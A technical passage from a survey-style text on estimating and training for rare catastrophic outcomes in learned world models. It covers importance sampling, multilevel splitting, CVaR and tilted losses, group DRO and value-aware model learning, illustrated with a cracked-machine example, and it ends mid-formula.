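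They balanced the replay buffer by storing rewarded and unrewarded episodes separately and limiting the unrewarded store to the size of the rewarded one. They did not correct for this resampling, which does little harm in this task because the flip follows almost directly from the arm's movement. But a cracked machine's failure is largely chance, so sampling equal numbers of failed and uneventful visits would raise the best forecast of its failure to about two in three at $w = 1/2$.

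*Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) partly corrects for rarity when training an agent based on DreamerV3. Winning episodes are rare early in training, so the method replays badly predicted experience more often and divides each class's loss by the square root of the class's frequency. A class 10,000 times rarer than another would get 100 times the weight, the same as in the row for $\beta = 0.5$.

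Other buffers do not need anyone to specify which events matter. *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation* (2023) reports that the Dreamer agent adapted better to changing environments when it more often replayed experience that its world model had rarely trained on or predicted badly. But prediction error is a poor guide to chance failures. Even a perfect forecast of $e$ has a loss of 9.2 nats when a cracked machine fails, so a buffer that ranks experience by error alone will replay that failure indefinitely.

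*PROWL* (2026) ranks trajectories by learning progress as well as error, which should lower the rank of events that more training cannot make predictable. It also trains a policy to produce trajectories that a video world model predicts badly, while a penalty keeps the policy close to ordinary behaviour. The world model then trains on these trajectories. This can uncover errors that passive recording would miss, but the policy has to produce a rare event at least once before a buffer can repeat it.

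### Poor proposals and exploding weights

A proposal has to make the right failures common. Suppose a cracked machine fails from a large shock with probability 0.00009 and from overheating with probability 0.00001. An engineer who knows only about shocks builds a proposal in which a cycle ends in a shock failure with probability 0.5 and in overheating with probability 0.000001.

After 1,000 cycles, the estimate of $e$ is almost always close to 0.00009, with an apparent error of only 3%. In about one run in 1,000, a single overheating failure appears with a weight of 10 and pushes the estimate to about 0.01, a hundred times too high. Hardly any single run gives the correct estimate, even though the average over all runs is correct. During training, that failure would produce a gradient about 50,000 times larger than a typical one.

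If the proposal never produced overheating, even the average would be wrong, and the results would not show the error. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that an unbiased estimate requires the proposal to give some probability to every situation that can occur and lead to failure. Their proposal relies on a learned predictor of failure, which may be wrong, so they raise its output to an adjustable power. A smaller power spreads the samples more evenly, which helps when the predictor underestimates some risks.

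Another safeguard is to draw half the cycles from the true distribution. No weight can then exceed 2, because the proposal's probability for any outcome is at least half the true one. However, the engineer needs about three times as many cycles to measure the shock failures, and overheating, the unknown failure, still appears only about once in 200,000 cycles.

Weights become much less stable over long sequences, because the weight of a trajectory is the product of the ratios at every step. If each ratio varies independently with a variance of 0.05, then after 200 steps the variance of the product is about 17,000. By the usual measure of effective sample size, a million weighted trajectories are then equivalent to about 58 unweighted ones. Kutsuna points out that, by this measure, importance sampling can never beat plain sampling. The measure is therefore useful for detecting unstable weights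 but not for showing how much a good proposal helps.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids these long products because it leaves the system's own behaviour unchanged. It breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common, and starts new simulations from the runs that reach each stage. If $A_0$ is the starting condition, $A_1, \dots, A_m$ are the stages and the last one is failure, then

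$$e = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(A_i \mid A_{i-1}).$$

Suppose a crack must lengthen through three stages within a cycle before the machine breaks. If each of these four steps, including the break, follows the previous one with probability 0.1, then $e$ is 0.0001. An engineer runs 3,600 trials from the start, saves the roughly 360 that reach the first stage, and launches 3,600 new trials from those saved states. Repeating this for the remaining steps estimates $e$ to within about 10%, if the trials at each step are close to independent. This takes 14,400 trials, compared with 1,000,000 for the same precision if every trial runs from the start, and the later trials are shorter because they start partway through the cycle.

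The number of trials needed depends on where the stages are placed. If the first three steps had probability 0.5 and the last had probability 0.0008, the same accuracy would take about 500,000 trials. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, notes that for a fixed number of stages the variance is lowest when all the steps are equally likely. He analyses a version that sets the stages automatically by repeatedly replacing the simulation that has made the least progress with one that has got further. In the ideal case, about 920 simulations and 8,500 replacements would estimate $e$ to within 10%.

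Splitting needs a measure of progress toward the event. If the machine breaks without warning, there are no intermediate stages, and splitting saves no computing effort. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) prove in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that their version of splitting is unbiased however it groups the partial runs. They keep the total weight of each group fixed while moving computing effort between groups. A bad grouping increases the variance, so a single run can still miss the event.

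### Rare-event search with learned simulators

Learned simulators are fast, so they are useful for measuring progress toward a rare event. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used one to study heatwaves in France and the US Midwest. They ran 400 simulations of a physics-based climate model called PlaSim. Every five days, a learned weather model made 100 forecasts from each simulation, predicting the average temperature in the target week. The algorithm tended to copy simulations with hot forecasts and stop those with cool ones, and it adjusted each simulation's weight to keep the probabilities unbiased.

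The method gave accurate estimates for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, the limit of the reference simulations. With the same amount of computation, plain simulation was accurate only for heatwaves as rare as about once in 50 years. For a once-in-10,000-years heatwave, the method was more than 100 times as efficient by most measures, although the gain in the precision of the French estimates was only about tenfold.

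Two comparisons show why the combined method worked. When the algorithm measured progress by the current temperature instead of a forecast, its estimates levelled off at about the 100-year heatwave. When Lancelin and colleagues sampled the learned model directly, 50,000 simulations gave wrong frequencies even for events that occur about once a decade. The learned model was accurate enough to rank the simulations but not to replace them. In the combined method, its errors waste computing time but don't bias the probabilities.

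Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026) sampled the learned model itself in *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*. They estimated how often Atlantic disturbances grow into strong cyclones from 98 starting states in the 2022 season. They divided this growth into stages of falling central pressure, from 1,000 hectopascals down to 975. The formation rate is the daily rate of reaching the first stage multiplied by the probabilities of reaching each of the four later stages from the one before.

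| Conditions before hurricane | Reaching 1,000 hPa, per day | Probabilities of the four steps | Formation rate per day | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | 0.084 | 0.26, 0.68, 0.60, 0.36 | 0.0031 | 10 |
| Fiona | 0.100 | 0.73, 0.91, 0.91, 0.28 | 0.0166 | 3 |
| Ian | 0.125 | 0.66, 0.89, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.0023 | 19 |

The factors also show where development tends to stall. The first step was the hardest before Earl, and the last step was the hardest before Ian. Across all 98 states, the speed-up ranged from 3 to 140, with a geometric mean of 14, and was largest where cyclones were rarest.

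The rates estimated by splitting averaged 1.03 times the rates from directly counting cyclones in the same learned model. This agreement supports the splitting calculation, but rates in the real atmosphere could be quite different, because the model has a coarse grid and holds sea-surface temperature fixed during each run. Splitting reproduces any error these simplifications cause.

Researchers can also use video world models to search for failures without estimating a probability. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) uses models that turn random noise into a video of the future and always produce the same video from the same noise. The method adjusts the noise over 10 to 20 steps until a vision-language model judges that the video shows a chosen event, such as coffee beans spilling. A second objective keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, which helps prevent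 implausible videos.

On robot tasks, the search raised the share of real failures the world model detected from 54% to 94%. Seo and colleagues then fine-tuned a robot's policy on successful demonstrations, giving a weight of 0.1 to those the search could turn into failures. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

The search shows whether a failure is possible in the model, but not how likely it is. Someone choosing between two actions may need to know that one fails half the time and the other once in a million, and a video of each failure does not show that. Hakim and Agrawal acknowledge the same limit in *Gray Swan Factory* (2026), where they searched a partly learned weather model for small changes that would turn Hurricane Fiona toward the US East Coast. They found a storm with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Hurricane Sandy's. None of 1,000 randomly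 perturbed forecasts came close to it, which suggests that such a storm is unlikely but does not give its probability.

### Rare cases have to come from outside a merged model

Better sampling measures a model's forecast more precisely but doesn't make it more accurate. With $w = 0.001$, a model that merges the sound and cracked machines gives each a one-in-ten-million probability of failure. Splitting could estimate that probability to within 10%, but the estimate would still be 1,000 times too low for the cracked machine. A StressDream-style search would find a failure for the sound machine as readily as for the cracked one, because the model predicts the same futures for both.

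If the log contained no failures, the model may have no failure branch to find. Seo and colleagues tested this with the driving model Vista. The original version, which had not trained on collisions, could not generate a collision even when they steered it toward one. In one example, the other vehicle disappeared. Random samples from a version trained on collisions matched the requested crashes better than steered samples from the original.

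The missing cases therefore have to come from the real system, from records, or from a simulator that represents the danger correctly. *WorldGuide* (2026) collects robot failures in a simulator by moving objects, scripting errors and adding noise to the controls. It also keeps failures from partly trained versions of the robot's policy, which tend to happen at critical moments such as grasping or releasing an object. The world model trains on these failures together with successful runs.

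How the new cases are selected affects the forecast. Running more cracked machines on a test rig and recording every cycle changes $w$ but leaves the failure probability of a cracked machine at 0.0001, so the forecast needs no correction. Keeping only the runs that failed biases the forecast unless someone records how much more common this makes failures in the data. Splitting in a trusted simulator provides this information because it gives each simulated event a weight. Lancelin and colleagues suggest using such events to train learned weather models.

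Choosing which situations to test can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed to find a failure. Uesato and colleagues trained their failure predictor on earlier versions of an agent, which failed more often but in related ways. In the median case, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes to find a failure as testing guided by the predictor in a driving simulator, and 3,100 times as many for a simulated humanoid, which fell only about once in 110,000 random episodes.

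This saving has a limit when failure depends on chance that nobody can observe or control. If one machine in 1,000 is cracked, estimating the overall failure rate to within 10% takes about a billion random visits. Testing only cracked machines reduces this to a million cycles. Choosing machines more carefully cannot reduce it further, so the engineer would also have to control the shocks or find intermediate stages at which to split the runs.

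The encoder also has to train on the new failures, because a frozen encoder that ignores the mark will keep giving the machines the same representation. Even then, it may not separate the machines unless the failures keep some extra weight in training or the model has a separate loss for the hazard.

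## Training on the worst losses

Reweighting and resampling both require someone to decide which events get extra weight. Risk-averse training makes this choice automatically by replacing the average training loss with a risk measure that gives the most weight to whatever the model currently predicts worst. A machine failure seems likely to get extra weight, because its loss is 9.2 nats even under a correct forecast.

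### CVaR of the training loss

CVaR at level $a$ is the average over the worst fraction $a$ of the losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give the formula that most training methods use. If $\ell$ is the loss on one example, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\ell) = \min_\eta \Bigl\{ \eta + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\ell-\eta,\,0)\bigr] \Bigr\}.$$

The best threshold $\eta$ is the loss that a fraction $a$ of the examples exceed. A training step computes the losses, finds this threshold, and updates the model only on the examples above it, each with weight $1/a$.

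CVaR is also a worst-case reweighting of the data. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, write it in the equivalent form

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a(\ell) = \max_r\, \mathbb{E}[r\,\ell] \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le r \le \frac{1}{a},\;\; \mathbb{E}[r] = 1.$$

An adversary choosing the weights $r$ to maximise the loss would give the largest loss the maximum weight, $1/a$, then do the same for the next largest, and so on. Because the weights must average 1, the total weight is used up after a fraction $a$ of the examples, so the weighted loss equals the average loss over the worst fraction $a$. Training against worst-case weights is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO).

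In the machine example, $w = 1/2$ and $a = 0.0001$. Failures occur on 0.00005 of visits, so they make up half of the worst fraction. The rest are uneventful visits with almost no loss. CVaR is half of 9.21, or 4.61 nats, with the true forecasts and half of 9.90, or 4.95 nats, with the merged forecast. Merging therefore raises CVaR by $\tfrac12\ln 2$, about 0.35 nats, which is 10,000 times the 0.000035 nats it adds to the average loss. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) derives the same factor of $1/a$ for a motion planner whose worse branch is rare.

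### The best forecast is no longer the true one

The figure of 0.35 nats was calculated using the forecasts both models had under ordinary log loss. Training to minimise CVaR changes those forecasts. In the example, the worst fraction contains equal amounts of failures and uneventful visits to cracked machines, so the forecast that minimises CVaR for a cracked machine is one half. The merged model does best with the same forecast and reaches the same CVaR, 0.69 nats, so merging does not increase the CVaR.

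A model that can tell sound machines from cracked ones gains nothing from forecasting the sound ones correctly. The losses on the sound machines stay outside the worst fraction as long as their forecast risk is no higher than that of the cracked machines.

The same happens at every level $a$ up to $w$. At levels above $w$, a model that separates the machines reports the true 0.0001, and merging costs about

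$$\frac{w}{a}\,e\,\ln\frac{a}{w}.$$

This is the formula for ordinary log loss with $w/a$ in place of $w$, so the penalty again cannot exceed about $0.37e$. In the table, both models can adjust their forecasts.

| CVaR level $a$ | Forecast for cracked, $w = 1/2$ | Merging cost, $w = 1/2$ | Forecast for cracked, $w = 0.001$ | Merging cost, $w = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average loss) | 0.0001 | 0.000035 | 0.0001 | 0.0000007 |
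| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0000046 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000023 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |

CVaR helps only when cracked machines are rare and the level is above their share of the visits. An engineer who doesn't know $w$ can easily pick a level that removes all pressure to separate the machines.

Oren and colleagues illustrate the same distortion with six sentences, one of them ungrammatical and extremely rare. A language model that minimises CVaR at a low enough level gives all six the same probability.

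### Tilted losses and expectiles

CVaR ignores everything below its threshold. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, study a smoother objective:

$$\tilde R_t = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp(t\,\ell_i)\Bigr).$$

The gradient of the tilted objective is a weighted average of the per-example gradients, with weights proportional to $\exp(t\,\ell_i)$. The objective approaches the average loss as the tilt $t$ goes to zero and the largest loss as $t$ goes to infinity. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) identifies the expected version of this objective with the entropic risk function that Howard and Matheson introduced in 1972.

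A tilted log loss also changes the best forecast. For a yes-or-no outcome with true probability $e$, the best forecast $p^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \Bigl(\frac{e}{1-e}\Bigr)^{1/(1+t)}.$$

At $t = 1$ this is roughly the square root of $e$, so the model forecasts 0.01 for a cracked machine instead of 0.0001. If the model has fitted each situation exactly, raising the forecast odds to the power $1+t$ recovers the true odds. The forecasts also keep the risks in the correct order, which CVaR does not guarantee.

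Tembine (2026), in *Risk-Aware Information Theory*, replaces the average in the log loss with an expectile and calls the result the expectile cross-entropy. With a parameter $\tau$ between 0 and 1, it is the number $m$ that solves

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\ell-m,0)\bigr] = (1-\tau)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(m-\ell,0)\bigr].$$

At $\tau = 1/2$, $m$ is the ordinary average. Tembine proves that $m$ rises strictly with $\tau$ unless the loss is constant. One can compute $m$ by starting from a guess, giving weight $\tau$ to losses above it and $1-\tau$ to those below, taking the weighted average as the next guess, and repeating. At $\tau = 0.9999$, a loss above $m$ has 9,999 times the weight of one below it, but the losses below still affect $m$.

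The next table applies these objectives to the failure forecast alone. The "old forecasts" are the true and merged probabilities from ordinary log loss.

| Objective | Best forecast for cracked, $w = 1/2$ | Merging cost with old forecasts, $w = 1/2$ | Merging cost with new forecasts, $w = 1/2$ | Merging cost with new forecasts, $w = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log loss | 0.0001 | 0.000035 | 0.000035 | 0.0000007 |
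| CVaR, $a = 0.0001$ | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilted, $t = 1$ | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.0041 | 0.0006 |
| Expectile, $\tau = 0.9999$ | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.0026 |

Tilted and expectile training therefore push the model to keep the mark, but they do this by inflating the failure forecast, much as giving failures extra weight does. The forecast needs correcting before anyone uses it to make decisions.

### Estimating the tail from small batches

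The worst 0.0001 of a batch of 256 visits is about a fortieth of one visit, so the batch estimate is just the largest loss in the batch, which rarely comes from a failure. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) bounds the bias from estimating CVaR in batches. For convex losses, it gives an algorithm whose number of gradient evaluations grows in proportion to $1/a$, compared with $1/a^2$ in earlier guarantees.

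Neural networks have no such guarantee. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (2019) attributes the failure of CVaR training in deep networks to noisy batch gradients, and proposes AdaCVaR. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses AdaCVaR as a comparison and describes how it works. A sampler keeps a weight for each training example and raises it when the example's loss is high. At each step, the sampler selects a fraction $a$ of the training set according to these weights, and the network minimises the ordinary average loss on a batch from that selection. This removes most of the wasted batches, but it carries the same risk of memorising as any other resampling of a fixed log.

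*An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) notes that gradient variance typically grows as the risk level becomes more extreme, so each step needs more samples. Fitting a smooth distribution to the largest losses can reduce the noise. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) did this for the worst 0.1% of a policy's costs. The main difference was a faster fall in risk early in training, rather than a lower final risk.

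### Large losses can come from noise

The most serious objection to all these objectives is that a large loss does not necessarily indicate danger. It can come from a wrong label or an unpredictable outcome.

Suppose dust crosses the camera lens on one visit in 1,000 and adds 12 nats to the image loss, whatever the model predicts. The worst 1 in 10,000 visits are then nearly all dusty. With the same forecasts as before, merging now raises CVaR by about 0.0003 nats instead of 0.35. Under a tilt of 1, dusty visits get about 99% of the total weight because of the added 12 nats, which training can't reduce.

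Zhai and colleagues tested how much this matters on real data. They trained small networks on about 5,000 records to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and found that CVaR training was erratic and less accurate than ordinary training, even for the worst-off demographic group. After they removed 1,000 records that an ordinary model fitted badly, CVaR training became accurate and stable. When they then reversed 20% of the remaining labels at random, performance fell slightly with ordinary training and sharply with CVaR training.

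Their remedy, DORO, discards the small fraction of examples with the largest losses in each batch and applies CVaR to the rest. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst-off group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending records | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| Photographs of faces | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| Online comments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

At one setting of the CVaR level, DORO worked best on the faces when it discarded 0.5% of the examples. For the machines, 0.5% would be far too much. Failures make up at most 0.005% of visits and have the largest losses, so DORO would discard them all.

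Li and colleagues face the same trade-off. A negative tilt suppresses large losses, and it raised accuracy from 28% to 46% on an image dataset with 80% label noise. But a tilt of $-0.5$ would also lower the best forecast for a cracked machine from 0.0001 to 0.00000001. No method can distinguish a bad label from a rare failure by the size of the loss alone. The theory is still new, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) describes itself as beginning the formal study of DRO with outliers in the training data.

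Even with all the noise removed, a risk measure of prediction loss would not account for harm. CVaR, like the average, gives equal weight to a crash and a harmless flicker of the lights if they are equally surprising. Prediction error is also not a good stand-in for success at a task. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing world models, found that prediction error correlated poorly with planning success for both models examined.

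Lower worst-case losses also don't guarantee a reliable estimate of the remaining risk. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note that tail-weighted training can reduce a model's highest risk scores without making those scores easier to forecast. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, they fine-tuned the model directly on the error of such a forecast. This cut the squared error about 60-fold, while training the model to minimise the risk instead cut it less than sixfold.

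### Measuring regret instead of loss

One reply to the noise objection is to subtract the loss that even the best model would have. The remainder, called the regret, excludes loss from unpredictable details such as dust.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with two data sources. One always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict the same value for both, either 0.3 or 0.6, under squared error.

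| Prediction | Loss on constant source | Loss on random source | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss selects 0.6, which is slightly better on the random source and much worse on the constant one. Minimising the worst regret selects 0.3. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) shows that, under squared error, the model with the smallest worst-case regret is also closest to the true conditional average in the worst case, which is what a forecaster wants.

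Minimising the worst regret can also select a poor model. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model is perfect on the first source and useless on the second. Every reasonable compromise has a large regret on the first source, because regret there is measured against that model. The method then selects a model with a loss of 0.5 on the first source and 0.9 on the second. It rejects one whose loss is barely higher on the first source and only 0.4 on the second.

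### Worst case over groups

The other reply is to stop the adversary from choosing single outcomes. Group DRO divides the data into groups $g$ and minimises the largest group average:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\; \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid g].$$

If a group contains every visit to a cracked machine, including those without a failure, the best forecast for that group is still the true failure probability, and chance within the group no longer distorts it.

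Oren and colleagues combined groups with regret. A language model trained only on restaurant reviews had a perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss per word) of 32 on other reviews. Adding nine times as much news to the training data raised this to 43. They sorted sentences into ten topics by automatic clustering, estimated the achievable loss for each topic with a simple word-pair model, and applied CVaR to the topics' regrets. This lowered the perplexity by 5.5 points. Without topics, perplexity exceeded 80 because the worst-case subset could consist entirely of garbled sentences. Without the regret correction, training concentrated on news, which is inherently harder to predict.

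For the machines, the choice between loss and regret decides whether group DRO does anything about merging. Let the two groups be sound and cracked machines. Under the plain loss, the cracked group is always the worst, and a merged model can match the best possible result by forecasting 0.0001 for every machine. Merging costs nothing. Under regret, the merged model also pays for its error on sound machines. Its best forecast is 0.000037, and the cost of merging is

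$$0.37\,e \approx 0.000037 \text{ nats}$$

whatever the share of cracked machines. At $w = 0.001$ this is about 53 times the cost under the average loss. It is also the ceiling for ordinary log loss, so group regret keeps the forecasts honest but leaves the pressure to separate the machines weak. Of the objectives here, only those that distort the forecast make the pressure strong.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) found that group DRO alone fails in large networks, which can fit every group's training data perfectly. The effect of the weights then fades, as described under "Reweighting the loss toward rare outcomes". Adding a strong penalty on large parameters, or stopping training early, raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points.

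Group methods need someone to supply the labels. Grouping by "cracked" requires knowing about the mark, just as weighting the cracked machines does. Automatic clustering would probably sort machines by conspicuous features such as paint. Each group also needs enough failures. If the log contains no failures from cracked machines, that group's measured loss is close to zero, and group DRO gives it almost no weight.

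Plain CVaR needs no group labels during training, but Zhai and colleagues used group labels on held-out data to choose between trained models, and found this choice very hard without them.

### Gathering data where the world model is worst

WAKER, the method in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, applies the worst-case idea to environments by changing the training data rather than the loss. It trains one world model across many versions of an environment, such as rooms with different numbers of blocks, before anyone specifies a task. It aims to minimize the model's largest error across versions, because this error limits the regret of any policy trained inside the model.

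The true error is unknown, so WAKER trains several transition models and measures how much their average predictions disagree. It then repeats four steps:

1. With probability 0.2, pick a version of the environment at random. Otherwise, favour versions with high estimated error.
2. Run an exploration policy there and store the experience.
3. Train the world model on all the stored experience with its usual loss.
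4. Update the error estimates from imagined trajectories.

The paper's experiments use simulated robots that walk or hop over uneven ground and others that push blocks to target positions. After training the world model, the researchers trained a policy inside it for each task and ran each policy in 100 random environments. Each score below is the average of the ten worst runs.

| Task | WAKER | Uniform sampling | Hardest environment only |
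|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks (point robot) | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sort blocks (car robot) | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Walk on uneven ground | 818 | 749 | 543 |
| Hop on uneven ground | 342 | 279 | 223 |
| Stand (hopping robot) | 640 | 662 | 507 |

WAKER did best on most tasks, with similar or better average scores. It also reduced the model's image prediction error on the worst tenth of trajectories. Training only on the hardest environment did badly, so training needed to cover the others too. With one more block than in training, the point robot averaged 0.53 with WAKER and 0.33 with uniform sampling.

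Disagreement between models is a better guide than raw loss, because models that have all learned the same odds for a chance event agree about it. But WAKER's theory assumes that the encoder retains everything needed to predict the future, and therefore that no merging occurs. Its transition models all read the same latent state, so if the encoder has dropped the mark, they can all predict the same wrong risk. WAKER also needs environment settings it can vary, and a factory has no setting that controls hidden cracks.

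### Recent uses in world models

Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly used worst-case losses in secondary parts of world-model training. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) comes closest to changing the main objective. It perturbs latent states in the direction that most increases the prediction error, then trains the model on the perturbed trajectories. This makes planning more stable, but small perturbations of recorded states don't add failures that are missing from the data.

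*Where World Models Break* (2026) uses CVaR to find a model's errors rather than to train the model. For each candidate starting situation, it averages the largest 40% of prediction errors over several random seeds and searches for situations where this average is high.

In driving, *RiskWorld* (2026) applies the idea to a hazard forecast. It freezes the representation and the model of how the scene evolves, then trains a small component that helps predict collisions. The loss emphasises difficult predictions and adds a term for the largest losses in each sample, while the sampler balances collisions against uneventful cases. This ties the large losses to a known danger, but it cannot separate situations that the frozen parts have already merged.

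Other methods choose the worst case by its effect on the agent. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes RAMBO, which trains a dynamics model to make the current policy perform badly while keeping the model within a set of plausible dynamics. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, keep an ensemble of dynamics models and sample more often from those that are worse for the current policy. Neither method would put extra emphasis on a harmless flicker of the lights, because it doesn't lower the agent's reward.

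## Training the model to preserve risk as well as average return

A loss built only on prediction errors doesn't measure harm, even when it averages only the worst errors. To account for harm, an objective has to score the model by the decisions it supports, which means assigning a reward or penalty to each outcome.

### When better predictions give worse decisions

Most agents that plan with a learned model train it to maximise the likelihood of the next state, but a controller then uses it to maximise reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this mismatch and measured it on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a half-cheetah robot run. They compared 1,000 models of the first task and 2,400 of the second. On recordings of expert control, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more reward.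 On data spread over all possible states, there was no clear relationship between likelihood and reward.

In one experiment, researchers searched for changes to a pole-balancing model that would lower its reward without lowering its likelihood. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly.

Their proposed remedy gives each training example the weight

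$$\omega = c\,e^{-d},$$

where $d$ is the distance from the example's state and action to the nearest point on an expert trajectory. Examples on the trajectory have weight 1, and those at the edge of the data have weight 0. This helped when data were scarce but made results more variable when they were plentiful. When the training data lay too close to the trajectory, control got worse, because the model was unreliable once the controller strayed from it.

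This weighting can underweight hazards that a good plan avoids. A good operator stops every cracked machine, so a cycle in which a cracked machine runs is far from the best trajectory and gets little weight. But a planner can learn to stop cracked machines only if the model accurately predicts what happens when they run.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers that propose solutions to this mismatch. One method trains the model toward a distribution that weights each trajectory's true probability by its return. If a machine earns 1 for every cycle it runs, early failures have low returns, so this target understates their probability.

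The survey also bounds the error in a policy's expected return. The bound's model-error term is proportional to $R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step and $\epsilon$ is the model's average excess log loss. If a larger worst-case penalty raises $R_{\max}$ tenfold, $\epsilon$ has to fall a hundredfold to keep that term the same.

### Comparing expected returns

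Value-aware learning puts the reward into the model's loss. Let $V(x)$ be the value of state $x$, meaning the expected total of future rewards from there. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, give the basic loss as

$$\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[V(\hat x')] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[V(x')]\Bigr)^2,$$

where the model $\hat p$ predicts the next state $\hat x'$ and the environment $P$ produces $x'$. A model with zero loss need not predict the next state correctly, only its average value. A value-equivalent model reproduces these expected values and may ignore everything else. Kim places in this class MuZero, DeepMind's program that learned to play board and video games without being given the rules, and TD-MPC2, a method for controlling simulated robots.

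With the earlier failure cost of $C = 1{,}000{,}000$, running a cracked machine costs 100 per cycle on average and running a sound one costs 0. Merging the two raises a squared error on expected cost by

$$w(1-w)(eC)^2,$$

which is 2,500 at $w = 1/2$ and about 10 at $w = 0.001$. These figures are in squared units of cost, so they are not comparable with nats, but they are comparable with other terms of the same loss. At $w = 1/2$, losing a difference in electricity use worth 1 per cycle adds 0.25, and losing a harmless patch of paint adds nothing. The crack now matters 10,000 times as much as the electricity.

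In practice, a training step compares samples instead of exact averages. Voelcker and colleagues prove that this adds a penalty on the variance of the model's own predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(V(\hat x') - V(x'))^2\bigr] = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[V(\hat x')] - \mathbb{E}[V(x')]\bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(V(\hat x')) + \text{constant}.$$

For a rare catastrophe, this penalty is disastrous. Suppose the model draws a failure with probability $p$ while the real machine fails with probability $e$. The loss is $C^2$ whenever the two outcomes differ, which happens with probability

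$$p(1-e) + e(1-p) = e + p(1-2e).$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0$, so it trains the model to predict that a cracked machine never fails. Averaging several of the model's draws before comparing them with the real outcome helps only with more than $1/(2e)$ draws per prediction, which is 5,000 here.

Voelcker and colleagues correct the bias by estimating the variance from two or more of the model's draws and subtracting it. The correction clearly improved training with a MuZero-style loss on simulated humanoid robots but made less difference on simulated dogs.

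Most value-aware systems avoid the penalty by using a deterministic model, which has no variance. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, such a model can reproduce the expected value exactly even when the environment is random. For a cracked machine, it could predict a single next state worth −100, which is neither a running machine nor a wreck. This is enough to decide whether stopping is better on average, but the model no longer represents failure as a possible outcome.

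Another approach trains the encoder to keep states apart. *Bisimulation Metric for Model Predictive Control* (Shimizu and Tomizuka, 2024) trains the distance between two latent states to match the difference in their rewards plus the discounted distance between their successors. Its guarantee covers only expected value, not risk. Its loss also compares single observed rewards, which is misleading when failures are random. The observed costs of two visits to cracked machines differ by 200 on average, because either visit may end in failure, while those of a cracked and a sound machine differ by only 100.

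### How current models scale a large cost

A value-based loss preserves the feature that marks a catastrophic branch only if the catastrophe's negative reward enters the loss at full size. Many systems shrink large rewards, however, because a single failure with a squared error of $10^{12}$ would outweigh everything else in a batch.

Hafner and colleagues compress rewards in DreamerV3 with the function

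$$\mathrm{symlog}(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1),$$

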